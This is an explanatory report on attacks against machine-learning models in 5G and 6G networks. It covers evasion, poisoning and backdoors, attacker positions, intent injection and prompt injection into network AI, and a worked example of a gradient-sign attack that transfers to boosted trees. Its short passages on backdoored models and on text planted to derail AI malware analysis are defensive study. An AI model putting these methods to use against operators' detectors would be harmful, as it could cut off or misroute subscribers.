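# Resilience attacks on trained machine-learning models in beyond-5G and 6G networks

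## What do trained models do in 5G and 6G networks, and what is a resilience attack?

A resilience attack is an attempt to make a trained machine-learning model give wrong outputs, either by manipulating its inputs or by corrupting the data it learns from. These attacks matter in mobile networks because operators and equipment makers increasingly leave decisions to such models, which learn their rules from examples instead of having an engineer write them. Some models sort traffic by type or look for intruders. Others predict where a phone will move next or decide how much radio capacity it gets. The research concerns fifth-generation (5G) networks and Beyond 5G (B5G), which covers the later releases of 5G and the research leading to 6G.

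### From the phone to the internet

A phone sends its data by radio to a base station. The base stations and the software that runs them form the radio access network (RAN). The RAN sends the data to the 5G core, which authenticates users, sets up their sessions and routes their data to the internet.

The core is a set of programs called network functions. *Towards Supporting Intelligence in 5G/6G Core Networks* (Chouman, Manias and Shami, 2022) describes how they divide the work. The Access and Mobility Management Function (AMF) takes part in most of the signalling with phones and base stations. The Session Management Function (SMF) opens, changes and closes each phone's sessions and assigns the phone an internet address. The User Plane Function (UPF) forwards users' data under the SMF's control. The core therefore carries both users' data and the signalling messages the network uses to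 manage their connections, and a model may work on either.

Traffic classifiers and intrusion detectors mostly need users' data, so engineers place them where that data passes. In a test network described by SPATIAL, a European research project on trustworthy AI, a probe between the RAN and the core analyses the traffic in real time. Other designs use traffic summaries from the UPF. Anomaly detectors can use these summaries or records of when sessions open and close. A model that predicts movement depends on the AMF, which tracks each phone as it moves. Models that allocate radio resources belong in the RAN.

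The Network Data Analytics Function (NWDAF) is the standard place for analytics in the core network. The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), which writes the technical specifications for mobile networks, introduced it to collect data from other functions, run statistical or machine-learning models on that data, and supply the results. It has two logical parts, one that trains models and one that runs them, and an operator can deploy either or both (Shafiei Ardestani, Saha and colleagues, 2025, *Towards NWDAF-enabled Analytics and Closed-Loop Automation in 5G Networks*). Other core functions subscribe to the results and can act on them without waiting for a person.

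The corresponding development in the radio network is O-RAN, an open architecture that an alliance of operators and vendors has been specifying since 2018. It splits the base station into separate units with published interfaces, so operators can combine products from several suppliers. Its controller, the RAN Intelligent Controller (RIC), comes in two versions. *ML-Enabled Open RAN* (Kirana, Keyela and colleagues, 2026) describes a non-real-time RIC, which manages policies and model training on timescales above one second, and a near-real-time RIC, which adjusts the radio network within 10 milliseconds to one second. Third-party applications called xApps run on the near-real-time RIC. They read per-user and per-cell measurements from a shared database and may contain models that allocate radio capacity, steer handovers between cells or detect rogue base stations. Many of these models use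 reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to prefer those that earn a reward, such as higher data rates.

### Three kinds of detection

The literature often speaks of "detection" as if it were one task. There are three, and an attacker faces a different problem in each.

Traffic classification identifies the kind of traffic, such as web browsing, chatting or video streaming. The operator may use the result to prioritize demanding traffic or add capacity. The task does not assume an attacker, and a plain activity classifier has no category for malicious traffic. An attacker only has to make one activity look like another to mislead it.

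Intrusion detectors that recognise known attacks learn to separate malicious from legitimate traffic using labelled examples of both. They can be very accurate on attacks that resemble those examples, but they can't be relied on to detect attacks that don't.

An anomaly detection model learns what normal traffic looks like and flags whatever departs from it, so in principle it can detect attacks that nobody has recorded before. One NWDAF design that Shafiei Ardestani and colleagues review uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. Because the autoencoder is trained on normal traffic, it reconstructs such traffic well, and a large reconstruction error suggests something unusual. Unusual traffic isn't always malicious, since a crowd leaving a stadium can also cause it. An attacker trying to evade this kind of model aims to make malicious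 traffic look normal.

Product names and standards blur the distinction between anomaly detection and intrusion detection. For example, 3GPP defines an NWDAF report on "abnormal behaviour" of user devices, a name that suggests anomaly detection. The model that Shafiei Ardestani and colleagues built to produce this report is an intrusion detector, because it learned from recordings of known bots. Anyone judging an attack on such a system therefore has to check how the model was built.

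### One flow, from packets to disconnection

A reader can follow the data through the same system from start to finish. The team ran the system on open-source 5G software with simulated phones and base stations.

Suppose an infected phone begins to probe a series of servers. Its packets pass through the UPF, which keeps a running tally of packet sizes and directions for each flow. A flow is all the packets of one connection, identified by their source and destination addresses and port numbers. Every few seconds the UPF sends its tallies to the NWDAF, which stores them.

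The NWDAF then turns the tallies into a graph. Each internet address becomes a point, and an arrow from one point to another is labeled with the number of packets sent in that direction. For each address, the software counts the arrows going in and out, adds up the packets on them, and calculates how often the address lies on the shortest path between two others. These numbers form the feature vector, the list of values the model receives. For example, a phone that contacts twenty servers in quick succession will have many outgoing arrows.

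The model is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote. If the vote goes against the phone, the NWDAF notifies the SMF, the SMF instructs the UPF to release the session, and the phone loses its connection without a person reviewing the decision.

The researchers timed this loop by setting up 20 target servers, starting bot-like scanning from a simulated phone, and recording when the phone lost contact. They repeated the test 20 times at each reporting interval of one, three and five seconds. Shorter intervals led to faster disconnection, but the largest delay came from waiting until the model had enough data to recognise the pattern. Collecting data for longer can improve accuracy, but it also leaves the bot online for longer. The researchers evaluated delay and computing load and found that the loop works quickly, but they did not measure how often it would disconnect an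 innocent subscriber's phone.

Feature vectors vary from system to system. SPATIAL's anomaly detector uses 59 features, some taken from packet headers and others from statistics on whole flows, and the software can compute them even when the traffic is encrypted. In both systems the model receives a summary of the traffic, not the traffic itself, so an experimenter studying attacks can edit the numbers in a feature vector directly. The result may not correspond to any possible traffic. For example, the average packet size might not equal the total volume divided by the packet count. A packet-level attack is harder because it must produce packets that a device can send and that still serve their purpose.

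### Where 6G stands

No 6G standard exists yet. 3GPP will issue the first 6G specifications in its Release 21. In Singapore in June 2026, it settled the timetable: service requirements by March 2027, the architecture by June 2028, the protocols by December 2028, and the final machine-readable interface definitions by March 2029 (Lipford, 2026, *June 3GPP meetings mark beginning of 6G era for public safety*). At that point, the study of the 6G system architecture was about half complete. 3GPP has completed its study of radio scenarios and requirements (3GPP, 2026, *First 6G RAN study approved*).

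The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, sets the performance targets that candidate radio technologies must meet. ITU's *IMT-2030* (2026) reports that the agency's experts agreed on 20 draft requirements in February 2026, seven of them new, and scheduled formal approval for 1 December. The requirements are based on six usage scenarios, one of which is "Artificial intelligence and communication".

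How AI will fit into the 6G core is still undecided. *AI architecture remains unsettled as 6G core timeline compresses* (Tomás, October 2026) reported that 3GPP was studying three options: building AI into the network functions, supporting it through a separate AI domain, or moving to an architecture based more on software agents. Experiments on "6G" models therefore have to use 5G software, 5G test networks or general traffic recordings. Their results will apply to 6G only to the extent that the final design gives models similar data and powers.

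### What counts as a resilience attack

*From Opacity to Clarity* (Sandeepa, Senevirathna and colleagues, 2023) uses "resilience attacks" to mean attempts to undermine a model's outputs, and studies two of them, poisoning and evasion, on a classifier of network activity. The phrase is not common outside this line of work. Most researchers write "adversarial attack", but they use it with different meanings. Some mean only altered inputs, others include poisoning, and others also include attempts to copy a model or to find out whose data it was trained on. These last two kinds of attack can leave every output correct, so they are not resilience attacks.

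The property under test is usually called "robustness", meaning that a model keeps giving correct outputs when someone manipulates its inputs or its training data. Engineers often use "resilience" more broadly, to include recovery after a failure, and ITU lists "security and resilience" among the design principles for 6G networks as a whole. Sandeepa and colleagues measure resilience more narrowly, by an attack's impact (how much it harms the model) and its complexity (how much effort it takes the attacker), and not by how quickly a network recovers.

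An evasion attack changes a model's input without changing the model itself. If a model F assigns an input x to the class F(x), the attacker looks for an altered input x′ such that F(x′) ≠ F(x), within the limits of what can be changed in that situation. For example, an infected phone that scans servers might contact fewer of them, or contact them more slowly, until its traffic measurements resemble those of an ordinary phone. It would also get less scanning done, which is easy to overlook in an experiment that alters only feature vectors.

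A poisoning attack changes the model through its training. The learning procedure runs as designed, but on a mixture of honest data D and corrupted data Dₚ, so it produces a different F. Sandeepa and colleagues distinguish untargeted poisoning, which degrades the model in general, from targeted poisoning, which causes errors on particular inputs. For example, an attacker might add bot traffic labeled "benign" to the training set.

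A backdoor is a hidden rule, planted by poisoning, that makes the model err only when a chosen trigger appears. For example, the detector might recognise every bot except those whose connections open with an unusual pattern of packet sizes. Backdoors are hard to find because the model performs normally in any test that lacks the trigger. The attacker also doesn't need to search for a weak spot, as evasion requires, because they planted one.

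An attacker's chances of success depend heavily on what they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals and can calculate which small changes to an input will shift the output most. A black-box attacker does not know the internals but may still be able to send inputs and observe the results. If those results include a numerical score, a fall from 0.9 to 0.7 shows that the last change helped. Hard-label feedback is far less useful because it reveals only the decision, such as blocked or passed.

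The phone in the example gives its user at most hard-label feedback, which is whether the connection survives. A failed attempt can also prevent further ones, because the 3GPP specifications allow the SMF to end a suspicious device's session and refuse it new ones for a set period. A black-box attacker can avoid some of these failures by building a substitute model, designing an adversarial input against it, and relying on transfer, meaning the success of an input made for one model against a different one. How often transfer works has to be determined by experiment, and it strongly affects whether white-box results are relevant to real networks.

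### Models that keep learning

Poisoning can still affect a trained model in service when its parameters are updated. Traffic changes as people adopt new applications and devices, so a model that learned from last year's traffic gradually loses accuracy, a problem known as drift. Shafiei Ardestani and colleagues consider continuous updating essential for this reason. In their system, a service watches a registry of models and notifies the analytics software whenever a newer version appears, so a corrupted update could reach the detector by the same route as a good one.

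The sources of new training data matter as much as the update mechanism. SPATIAL's platform can retrain its models continuously on attack patterns from honeypots, which are decoy machines meant to attract attackers. An intruder who recognises a honeypot has some influence over what it records. Shafiei Ardestani and colleagues generated benign traffic by running scripts on simulated phones and collected the results through the NWDAF. That is safe in a laboratory, but an operator who gathered "normal" traffic from live subscribers in the same way would also collect whatever infected phones sent during that time.

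O-RAN has a similar cycle. Its management software stores historical measurements, trains models on them and, as Kirana and colleagues describe, tests each model before deploying it to a controller. Testing should catch a model whose general accuracy has collapsed, but it protects much less against a backdoor, for the reason given above. Reinforcement-learning models that keep learning in service give attackers another opening, because they train on the network conditions they encounter, which other people's devices help to create.

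In federated learning, many participants, such as phones or separate parts of a network, train a model on their own data and send model updates instead of raw data to a server that combines them. This protects privacy and saves bandwidth, but the server cannot inspect the data behind an update. Sandeepa and colleagues doubt that guaranteeing the security of every participant is feasible. In 2022, Chouman and colleagues listed data poisoning at the edge of the network among the risks of 6G.

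## Who can reach these models, and which attack scenarios matter?

A participant in federated learning helps train the model, but most attackers have much less access. What they can achieve depends on which data they can change before it reaches the model and how much of the network's response they can see.

### Seven positions

An attacker using a remote internet host has the least access. They control the size, number and timing of the packets they send, and can see whether anything comes back. Mobile operators usually block connections that a phone did not request, so the attacker often has to wait for a phone to contact the host, for instance through malware on the phone. The attacker would mainly use this access to evade an intrusion detector, but might also send traffic that makes a phone look infected.

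A subscriber's device can influence more models. Besides sending traffic, it reports its signal quality and, in some designs, its position to the network, and models in the RAN rely on those reports. An attacker who owns the device sees only the service it gets, but can add more devices for the price of a subscription each, and a set of cloned devices can mislead a model that predicts movement.

An attacker on an internal interface, such as the link that carries traffic counts from the UPF to the NWDAF, does not need to produce realistic packets. By listening, the attacker can learn which measurements the model receives and perhaps its outputs, both of which a black-box attacker usually lacks. An attacker who can also write to the link, or impersonate the function at one end of it, can change the measurements. Experiments that edit feature vectors in a dataset assume roughly this level of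 access, explicitly or not. Encryption and authentication between functions prevent most of these attacks where operators use them.

A compromised network function has the keys to those protected links. A hijacked UPF could report false counts for every phone it serves. A hijacked SMF could keep a bot's session open regardless of the model's output, so an attacker with that much control may have no reason to manipulate that output. Doing so makes sense mainly when it hides the intrusion or extends it to parts of the network the attacker doesn't control. *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* (2026) cites an example from Banerjee and colleagues, who showed that a malicious control function could sway the arbitration between several such functions by misreporting how useful each setting was to it.

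A malicious third-party application, such as an xApp, already has legitimate access to the controller and its data. According to *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks*, misleading reports from an xApp could set off false alarms about conflicts between applications, or block legitimate actions. The same openness also lets operators install their own threat-detection models without waiting for the equipment vendor, as Liang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Security and Privacy in O-RAN for 6G*.

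A federated-learning participant can change the update it sends to the server. The server usually sends the combined model back to every participant for the next round, so participants know the model's internals without breaking into anything. A malicious participant can try to degrade the model or plant a backdoor, but its influence shrinks as the number of honest participants grows.

A supplier of models or data knows the product thoroughly at delivery but may see nothing afterwards. A backdoor suits this position because the supplier can plant the trigger in advance and let an ordinary phone send it later. *Towards Resilient and Autonomous Networks* (2026) argues that a corrupted model would do more damage in 6G than in 5G. In 5G it affects one task, but if 6G bases all its software agents on a single foundation model (a large general-purpose model), a flaw in that model would affect the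 whole network. The argument depends on a design that 3GPP has not chosen.

The table compares these positions across four consequences. Its entries describe how an attack would work, including several possible attacks that nobody has tested on a mobile network.

| Attacker's position | Malicious traffic passed | Traffic given the wrong priority | Resources misallocated | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
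| Remote internet host | Reshapes its packets to resemble normal traffic | Pads or delays packets so that a flow changes category | Little direct influence | Sends a phone traffic that makes it look infected |
| Subscriber's device or devices | Scans more slowly or pads its traffic | Makes one activity look like another | Reports a false position or signal quality | Makes many phones behave oddly at once |
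| Spoofed or tapped interface | Edits the measurements of a malicious flow | Edits the measurements a classifier receives | Alters radio reports in transit | Inserts suspicious measurements for an innocent phone |
| Compromised network function | Sends false tallies or ignores the model's decision | Applies the wrong priority itself | Misreports what it needs | Reports innocent phones as suspicious |
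| Malicious third-party application | Misleads a detector on the same controller | Distorts the data behind traffic steering | Supplies false measurements or harmful instructions | Raises false conflict alarms |
| Federated-learning participant | Teaches the shared detector to accept one kind of attack | Blurs the line between traffic types | Biases a shared allocation model | Teaches the shared detector to flag normal traffic |
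| Supplier of models or data | Delivers a detector with a backdoor | Delivers mislabeled traffic | Delivers a model that favours certain devices | Delivers data in which a normal pattern counts as an attack |

In the automated system that Shafiei Ardestani and colleagues built, an alarm disconnects the phone without human review, so an attacker who can cause false alarms can cut off innocent subscribers.

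### Attacking from a phone, without seeing the result

The subscriber's position is the easiest of these to obtain. In *Wild Networks*, Apruzzese, Vladimirov and colleagues (2022) model an attacker in this position, whom they call "myopic" because the attacker cannot see beyond their own devices. The attacker wants to harm the operator. They can guess some of the features a model uses, perhaps from published papers, and can influence some of those by changing how their phone behaves. They know nothing about the model itself or its training data.

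Let r be the raw traffic or reports that a phone sends, and φ(r) the feature vector that the network computes from them. An experimenter who can edit the features directly may test the model F on φ(r) + ε for any ε. A phone's owner can change only what the phone sends, so the model receives φ(r + δ), where δ is the change to the raw data. This limits which feature vectors the owner can produce, and a change meant for one feature may alter others. For example, sending extra packets may also lengthen the phone's flows.

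The myopic attacker also gets almost no feedback. Unlike the usual black-box attacker, they never see the model's output and have to guess what it is. The network combines that output with other information, such as what all the other phones are doing, before it acts. If service worsens, the attacker can't tell whether their own change was the cause.

Most earlier experiments assumed that the attacker knew far more about the model. In *Examining Machine Learning for 5G and Beyond through an Adversarial Lens*, Usama, Mitra and colleagues (2020) attacked a neural network that recognises modulation, the way a radio signal encodes data. Their attacker had complete knowledge of the model and used it to compute small changes to the input that would cause wrong answers. Accuracy dropped sharply. To get that knowledge of a deployed model, an attacker would probably have to break into the operator's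 equipment or obtain the model from its supplier.

Usama and colleagues also tried a more realistic black-box attack. They took 200 perturbations that had worked against one neural radio system and applied them to another. The second system's accuracy fell from 95% to nearly 80% during the attack and then recovered. This was an easy test of whether the attack transfers between systems, because the second system was a modified version of the first.

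*Wild Networks* tested whether an attacker can succeed by guessing. It rebuilt six published types of 5G model from public data, changed the raw data only in ways a device owner could, and recomputed the features. The changes degraded the performance of five of the six models.

One model distinguished active use, such as web browsing, from background traffic, such as automatic update checks. An operator could use this to decide which slice, or reserved share of network resources, to give a phone. The attacker controlled six devices, about 5% of those in the recordings, and made them send extra packets or junk data. The model's accuracy fell sharply on three of these devices and barely changed on the other three, but the attacker would not know which were which.

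The same traffic could also poison the model, because operators retrain such models on recent data. The team replaced a growing share of the six devices' flows in the training set with altered ones. Performance across the whole network began to fall once that share reached half. At 90%, the highest share tested, the altered flows made up only about 5% of the training data.

False reports did more harm than altered traffic to a model that estimates the quality of a phone's radio connection. Changing only the packet count or only the byte count had no effect, but misreporting the received signal strength reduced the model's accuracy considerably. In a related test on measurements from a commercial 5G network, the model predicted each phone's next quality report from its previous 30 reports and kept learning as it ran. One false report a minute for ten minutes added substantial error, because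 each false value stayed in the history used for many later predictions.

Another model divided transmission power among 20 phones served by four base stations, based on the positions the phones reported. When one phone reported being further from its base station than it was, its spectral efficiency (the data rate it gets from a given amount of spectrum) rose by about 3%, while that of the other phones in its cell fell by 3% to 20%. The model computed a suitable allocation for the positions it received, but one of them was false. Checking the reported position might solve this problem, but making the model more robust would not.

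Apruzzese and colleagues tested their myopic attacker on the same modulation-recognition data that Usama and colleagues had used for a white-box attack, so the two attacks can be compared directly. The myopic attacker's random interference did less damage than the white-box attack, but it defeated both models tested once it was strong enough. At that strength, the attack starts to resemble ordinary jamming, which requires no theory of machine learning.

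The model that survived also assigned phones to slices, but it relied on values set inside the network, such as the permitted packet delay. The attacker could influence only the hour and day of a request, and no combination of the two changed the result. Against this attacker, choosing features that outsiders cannot control therefore protected the model better than any change to its training could have. Someone inside the network could still change the other values.

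The tests used reconstructions rather than live networks, and most covered a single model each. The team interviewed several telecom operators, who agreed that the attacks were feasible and that operators should take the threat into account. The argument is weaker on motive. The owner of the phone with the false position gained a little, but many of the attacks mostly worsen the attacker's own service. Apruzzese and colleagues reply that poor service can breach an operator's contractual guarantees and lead to complaints and penalties. That might attract a saboteur or a competitor with many devices, but it gives an ordinary criminal much less reason to attack.

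### How likely are these attacks?

Much of the evidence on what real attackers do comes from outside telecoms. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. They found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples, the altered inputs used in evasion attacks, or from gradients, the calculations behind most white-box attacks.

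They then examined data from a security company's working detector for phishing websites. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority looked unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the team found decades-old tricks that still worked.

The lack of recorded incidents is weaker evidence than it may seem, because successful evasions tend to go unnoticed, and a public database can't include attacks that nobody noticed. The search is also several years old and covered AI incidents in general, not attacks on mobile networks in particular. The team said they could not yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

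Still, later work on intrusion detection supports the same conclusion. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that a real attacker has no access to a deployed detector's gradients and that operators do not build these detectors for outsiders to query. It considers blind changes, made without knowledge of the model or feedback from it, to be the most practical attacks. This view calls for some caution, because the paper uses it to argue that the drawbacks of most defences against gradient attacks outweigh their benefits. But the attacker it considers practical is almost the same as the myopic one, and blind changes did real damage in *Wild Networks*.

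Laboratory studies can also overstate the danger by testing a model alone. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues observe in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that models in practice form part of larger pipelines. Facebook's spam filter, one of the cases in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, has several layers that mix machine learning with other techniques, and an attacker has to get past all of them. Models also change over time, and *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) criticises earlier reviews for ignoring this. An input designed to fool one version of a model may fail after the model is retrained, although retraining also gives attackers a chance to poison the model.

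The resources an attack requires matter as much as its feasibility, but researchers rarely measure them well, typically counting queries to the model. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their own expertise, so skilled labour was a large part of the resources they used.

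AI agents that can do this work should reduce the resources such attacks require. This is an inference from a contest between people, which did not measure how much an agent would save.

Attackers have begun to target AI systems. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) reports that the hacking group UAC-0099 put text in a malicious script to interfere with AI-assisted analysis of the code. The target was a malware analysis tool rather than a network model, but the use of text fits the view that real attackers prefer simple methods to mathematical ones.

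The number of models exposed to attack is also uncertain. In 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues could not obtain any 5G equipment with machine learning for research, because confidentiality agreements covered it. Villa, Guerra and colleagues (2026), in *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN*, report that more than 30 operators have committed to O-RAN and that pilot deployments are emerging. Liang and Zhang cite a forecast by the industry association 5G Americas of about 1.3 million Open RAN base stations by the end of the decade. Neither figure shows how many models are exposed, because an Open RAN base station does not have to use third-party models.

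Villa and colleagues combined the threats listed in O-RAN specifications with 35 research papers and public records of software vulnerabilities. The specifications list dozens of threats to some central components, including the unit that handles real-time radio processing, but few or no experiments had tested them. The vulnerabilities that researchers had actually found were mostly conventional. Of the 20 from research papers, 18 were found by fuzzing, which means feeding software malformed inputs to make it fail.

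An outsider could plausibly use ordinary bugs like these to reach the internal positions in the table. Keeping software patched is therefore part of protecting the models, even though it has nothing to do with machine learning.

### Attacks through operators' own requests

The attacks described so far work through traffic, measurements or training data. Intent-based networking adds another route. An operator states a desired outcome, called an intent, and software turns it into network settings. *SoK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to do this. The software may pick from options that the network controller supplies, write the missing parts of a configuration, or pass a formal version of the request to a program that calculates the answer. Whichever method it uses, the result can be correctly formatted and still wrong for the network.

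3GPP's specification for intents includes a check that a request is feasible before the network carries it out. An attacker's request, such as one to send a company's traffic to the wrong destination, may pass this check easily because it is feasible.

An attacker can reach the system by altering a genuine request on its way there. *A Secured Intent-Based Networking (sIBN) with Data-Driven Time-Aware Intrusion Detection* (2025) models an attacker who intercepts an intent I and replaces it with I′ at a gateway that does not check for changes. The software then builds a malicious configuration from I′. More stops along the way give attackers more chances to do this. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) raise this concern in *Security Considerations for Intent-Based Requests in Agentic Systems* about requests that pass between several programs and AI agents.

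The attacker could also be a customer. *Towards Resilient and Autonomous Networks* envisages a 6G model that takes instructions in ordinary language from operators and business customers. A customer could attack such a model without breaking in, by hiding instructions to it inside a normal-looking request. This technique is called prompt injection, and conventional input checks may not detect it.

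An attacker could also submit malicious intents under someone else's name. *On Identifying Adversarial Intent Injection in AI-Native 6G Networks* (2026), by researchers at the University of Ottawa and Nokia Bell Labs, studies this attack. *Intent injection attacks are a new worry for AI-native 6G networks* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the attacker in the study has a stolen key to the interface that accepts intents and mixes harmful requests with routine ones. In one example, a rule that drops and logs certain traffic becomes one that drops it with only limited logging, a change small enough for a busy reviewer to miss.

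The team built a dataset of 1,100 intents, partly with a language model. They wrote 20 basic attacks and nine variants of each, then mislabeled 130 intents to imitate ambiguity. A filter based on 88 suspicious terms caught only about 10% of the malicious intents, so the attacks were not obvious from their wording.

The main detectors examined runs of up to six consecutive requests, since an attacker's timing might reveal the attack. The researchers tested four timing patterns: steady, random, speeding up and slowing down. A detector trained on labeled examples caught between three-quarters and 96% of the runs that contained malicious requests, depending on the pattern. One trained only on normal activity did best overall in three patterns, but missed about a third of the malicious runs when the pace was steady. An earlier detector that judged requests one at a time caught roughly 50% to 60%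 of malicious cases.

These results are promising but come from an artificial test. The researchers chose both the attacks and their timing, and a real attacker who knew about the detector could choose a steady pace. The catch rates also do not show how many harmless runs a person would have to review. The experiments tested only detection, not how much damage the injected intents would do to a working network.

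An attack with a stolen key also differs from the others because the model that translates the intents may work as designed while an unauthorized person gives it orders. *Enhancing Secure Intent-Based Networking with an Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends strong authentication, limits on what each user may request, and records that tie every intent to a verified identity. Authentication alone would accept a stolen key, but tight limits would restrict what a thief could do with it.

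## How is a trained traffic classifier attacked, and how is the damage measured?

The most direct way to attack a traffic classifier is to change the numbers it receives. Sandeepa and colleagues did this to a classifier of network activity in a small 2023 experiment, which they also used to try out their two measures of resilience, impact and complexity. Their attacker has far more access than a subscriber. Repeating the attack on a real network would require a copy of the model and control of a link that carries feature vectors to the deployed model. Sandeepa and colleagues expect the gateway in front of a deployed model to stop most attempts.

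### The classifier and its data

The classifier sorts recordings of a user's traffic into web browsing, interactive use such as chatting, and video. Software reduces each recording to 22 features, which cover its duration and protocols, the amount of data sent in each direction, and the speed.

The classifier is a neural network trained on 279 recordings and tested on another 103. It is very small, with layers of 12, 8 and 3 units, but its roughly 400 adjustable parameters still outnumber the training examples. After 150 passes through the training data, it classified 99 of the 103 test recordings correctly (96.12%).

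This result is less impressive than it looks because the classes are very uneven. Of the 382 recordings, 304 are of web browsing, 34 of interactive use and 44 of video. If the test set has the same mix, a program that labelled every recording "web" would be right about 80% of the time. The test set would contain only about nine interactive recordings and twelve video recordings, too few to establish how well the model recognises either class.

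### How the attack works

The attack is the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), from a 2014 paper by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. It reuses the mathematics of training. During training, a model has a loss L, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct answer. The training software works out how L would change with each of the model's parameters, then adjusts the parameters to reduce it. FGSM leaves the parameters alone. It works out how L would change with each input feature, then moves every feature by the same amount in whichever direction increases L:

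x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original feature vector and x′ is the altered one. The gradient ∇ₓL contains the slope of the loss with respect to each feature, the sign function keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative, and ε sets the step size.

A logistic classifier with two features is enough to show the arithmetic. Its weights are 4 and −3 and its bias is −0.5, so it computes the score z = 4x₁ − 3x₂ − 0.5. It predicts class 1 when the score is positive and class 0 when it is negative. The input (0.6, 0.4), whose true class is 1, scores 2.4 − 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts this score into a probability of about 0.67 for class 1, so the prediction is correct but not made with high confidence.

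For an input from class 1, the loss is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of class 1. Its gradient with respect to the input is −(1 − 0.67) × (4, −3), or roughly (−1.3, 1.0), so the signs are (−1, +1). Moving each feature by ε = 0.15 in the direction of its sign lowers the first to 0.45 and raises the second to 0.55. The new score is 1.8 − 1.65 − 0.5 = −0.35, so the classifier now assigns the input to class 0.

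The score fell by 1.05, which is ε multiplied by the sum of the weights' sizes, 0.15 × (4 + 3). Any ε above 0.1 would have flipped this decision. Tiny changes can defeat a model with many features because this sum grows with each feature added. If the classifier had 22 features with weights of similar size, the sum would be about 77, and an ε of 0.01 would lower the score by 0.77.

Random changes of the same size are much less effective. Moving each of the two features up or down by 0.15 gives four combinations, only one of which flips the decision. With 22 features there are more than four million combinations, but for a linear model an attacker can find the most damaging one with a single gradient calculation. The myopic attacker in *Wild Networks* did not have the gradient and changed a phone's behaviour blindly.

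The software that trains a neural network can find the slope for each feature by working backwards through the layers, even though the network doesn't have one weight per feature. FGSM ignores the size of the slopes, so it takes a full step even when the network is so confident that they are close to zero. A neural network's decision boundary can curve, so the slopes at x may no longer hold at x′, and FGSM can't adjust because it takes only one step.

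Other attacks deal with this better. *Evaluating Resilience of Encrypted Traffic Classification Against Adversarial Evasion Attacks* (2021) used three of them to compare conventional machine-learning models with deep neural networks. Projected Gradient Descent takes many small steps, recalculating the gradient after each and keeping the total change within a limit. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that reaches the decision boundary. In the two-feature example, that change is (−0.112, +0.084), which has a straight-line length of 0.14, compared with 0.21 for the FGSM step.

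Zeroth Order Optimization (ZOO) estimates the gradient without access to the model's internals by changing one feature slightly and observing how the output changes. In the example, raising x₁ by 0.01 lifts the score from 0.70 to 0.74, which gives an estimated slope of 4. With 22 features, estimating the whole gradient this way takes at least 23 queries. The method also needs a numerical score. Under hard-label feedback, the model would return "class 1" both times, and the attacker could not estimate the slope.

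### What happened to the three models

Sandeepa and colleagues used the neural network's gradients to alter the feature vectors of all 103 test recordings. They then gave the altered vectors to the neural network and to two other types of model that are popular for network predictions, LightGBM and XGBoost.

| Model | How the attack was made | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Reported impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
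| Neural network | Directly, from its own gradients | 96% | 71% | 29% |
| LightGBM | By transfer from the neural network | 94% | 72% | 28% |
| XGBoost | By transfer from the neural network | 94% | 54% | 45% |

All three models ended up below the 80% or so that the program answering "web" every time would probably achieve.

With only 103 recordings, the margin of error on an accuracy of 71% is about nine points either way (1.96 × √(0.71 × 0.29/103)). The network's 25-point fall is much too large to be chance. But the one-point gap between the network and LightGBM after the attack is a single recording, too little to show which is more resilient. XGBoost did 18 points worse than LightGBM, and the choice of test recordings is unlikely to explain that difference. However, each model has only one result, and an XGBoost model trained on a different selection of recordings might have done better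 or worse.

More seriously, the paper does not give the value of ε. Any classifier will fail if its inputs change enough. If the features run from 0 to 1, a 25-point loss at ε = 0.01 would be alarming, because the traffic would hardly have changed. At ε = 0.5, every feature would have moved by half its range, and it would be surprising if the model still worked. A graph of accuracy against ε would show which case is closer to the truth and make the result comparable with other experiments.

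The attack was also untargeted, so any wrong answer counted as a success. A subscriber who wants web traffic to get the priority given to video needs the classifier to label it as video. FGSM can target a class by moving the features to reduce the loss measured against that class. The targeted and untargeted versions are equivalent with two classes but not with three, so the results don't show how many web recordings an attacker could pass off as video.

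### Why the attack transfers to decision trees

LightGBM and XGBoost both build boosted decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the upload volume exceeds a threshold, and outputs a number. Boosting adds trees one at a time, training each to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and sums their outputs to get a score. The score stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold, and then it jumps. Its slope with respect to the input is zero almost everywhere, so FGSM has no direction to follow. The "gradient" in the technique's full name, "gradient boosting", is a different one, which the software uses in training to determine what the next tree should correct.

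The trees can still misclassify an input that was produced using the neural network's gradient. Models trained for the same task on the same recordings tend to have roughly similar decision boundaries, so an input that crosses the neural network's boundary will often cross some of the trees' thresholds as well.

Two small decision trees can replace the linear classifier in the earlier example. One adds 1 to the score if x₁ is above 0.5 and subtracts 1 otherwise. The other adds 1 if x₂ is below 0.5 and subtracts 1 otherwise. The original input, (0.6, 0.4), scores 2, while the altered input, (0.45, 0.55), scores −2, so the attack transfers. But if the thresholds were 0.4 for x₁ and 0.6 for x₂, both inputs would score 2 and the attack would fail.

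Whether an attack transfers therefore depends partly on where the thresholds lie. An attack can cross more thresholds when many of them are close to the model's training examples. This might be why the attack degraded XGBoost more than LightGBM, but the experiment did not examine the trees.

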